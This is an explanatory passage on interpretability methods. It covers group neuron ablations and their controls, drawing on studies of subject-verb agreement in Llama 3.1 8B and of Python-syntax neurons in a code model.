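Removing a group of neurons can reveal a dependence that single removals miss. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form and ran two tests on 40 new pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. In one, they set all neurons outside the group to their average activation, which should leave the preference intact. In the other, they set the group itself to its average, which should remove the preference. The share that remains is

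(preference without the group − preference without any neurons) / (preference of the intact model − preference without any neurons).

About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, came close to a perfect result on both tests. Only the second test detects backup neurons, because the preference would remain if neurons outside the group could produce it.

Groups of neurons need controls as well. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tested a language model for code on elements of Python such as the "for" loop. For each element, he selected the 5% of neurons (7,373) whose activation differed most between the element and the same word used in another way, such as "for" in a comment. He then set their activations to zero and measured the loss where Python's grammar determines the next token.

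Across 16 elements, removing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than the average for 200 random groups of the same size. The difference was positive for 14 of the 16 elements. Part of such a difference can come from the neurons' activity alone. A cruder selection, which included neurons whose activations were large only because of token position in the prompt, gave a median difference of 0.73 nats.

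Wilam also compared the neurons selected for each of the 16 elements with 320 random groups. For eight elements, removing the selected neurons did more damage than removing any random group, which gives a p-value of 1/321. This barely stays below 0.05 after a Holm correction for 16 tests (16/321 is 0.0498). Ranks are safer than standard deviations here because a few random groups included very important neurons and did far more damage than the rest.

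The random groups had the same number of neurons but not the same activity. The selected neurons were also concentrated among those that respond to many elements of Python, so some of the damage from removing them may not be specific to the element being tested. Using control groups with matched activity, and measuring the loss at positions where the element isn't needed, would show how much of the damage is general.

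Even a well-controlled group result does not show that every neuron in the group matters, since a group of 200 could include many that contribute nothing. To test one member, the analyst can remove the rest of the group, then compare the effect of also removing that neuron with the effect of removing a matched neuron instead. In the three-node network with a backup, removing neuron 1 has no effect while neuron 2 is in place, but makes the network miss every dog once neuron 2 is gone.
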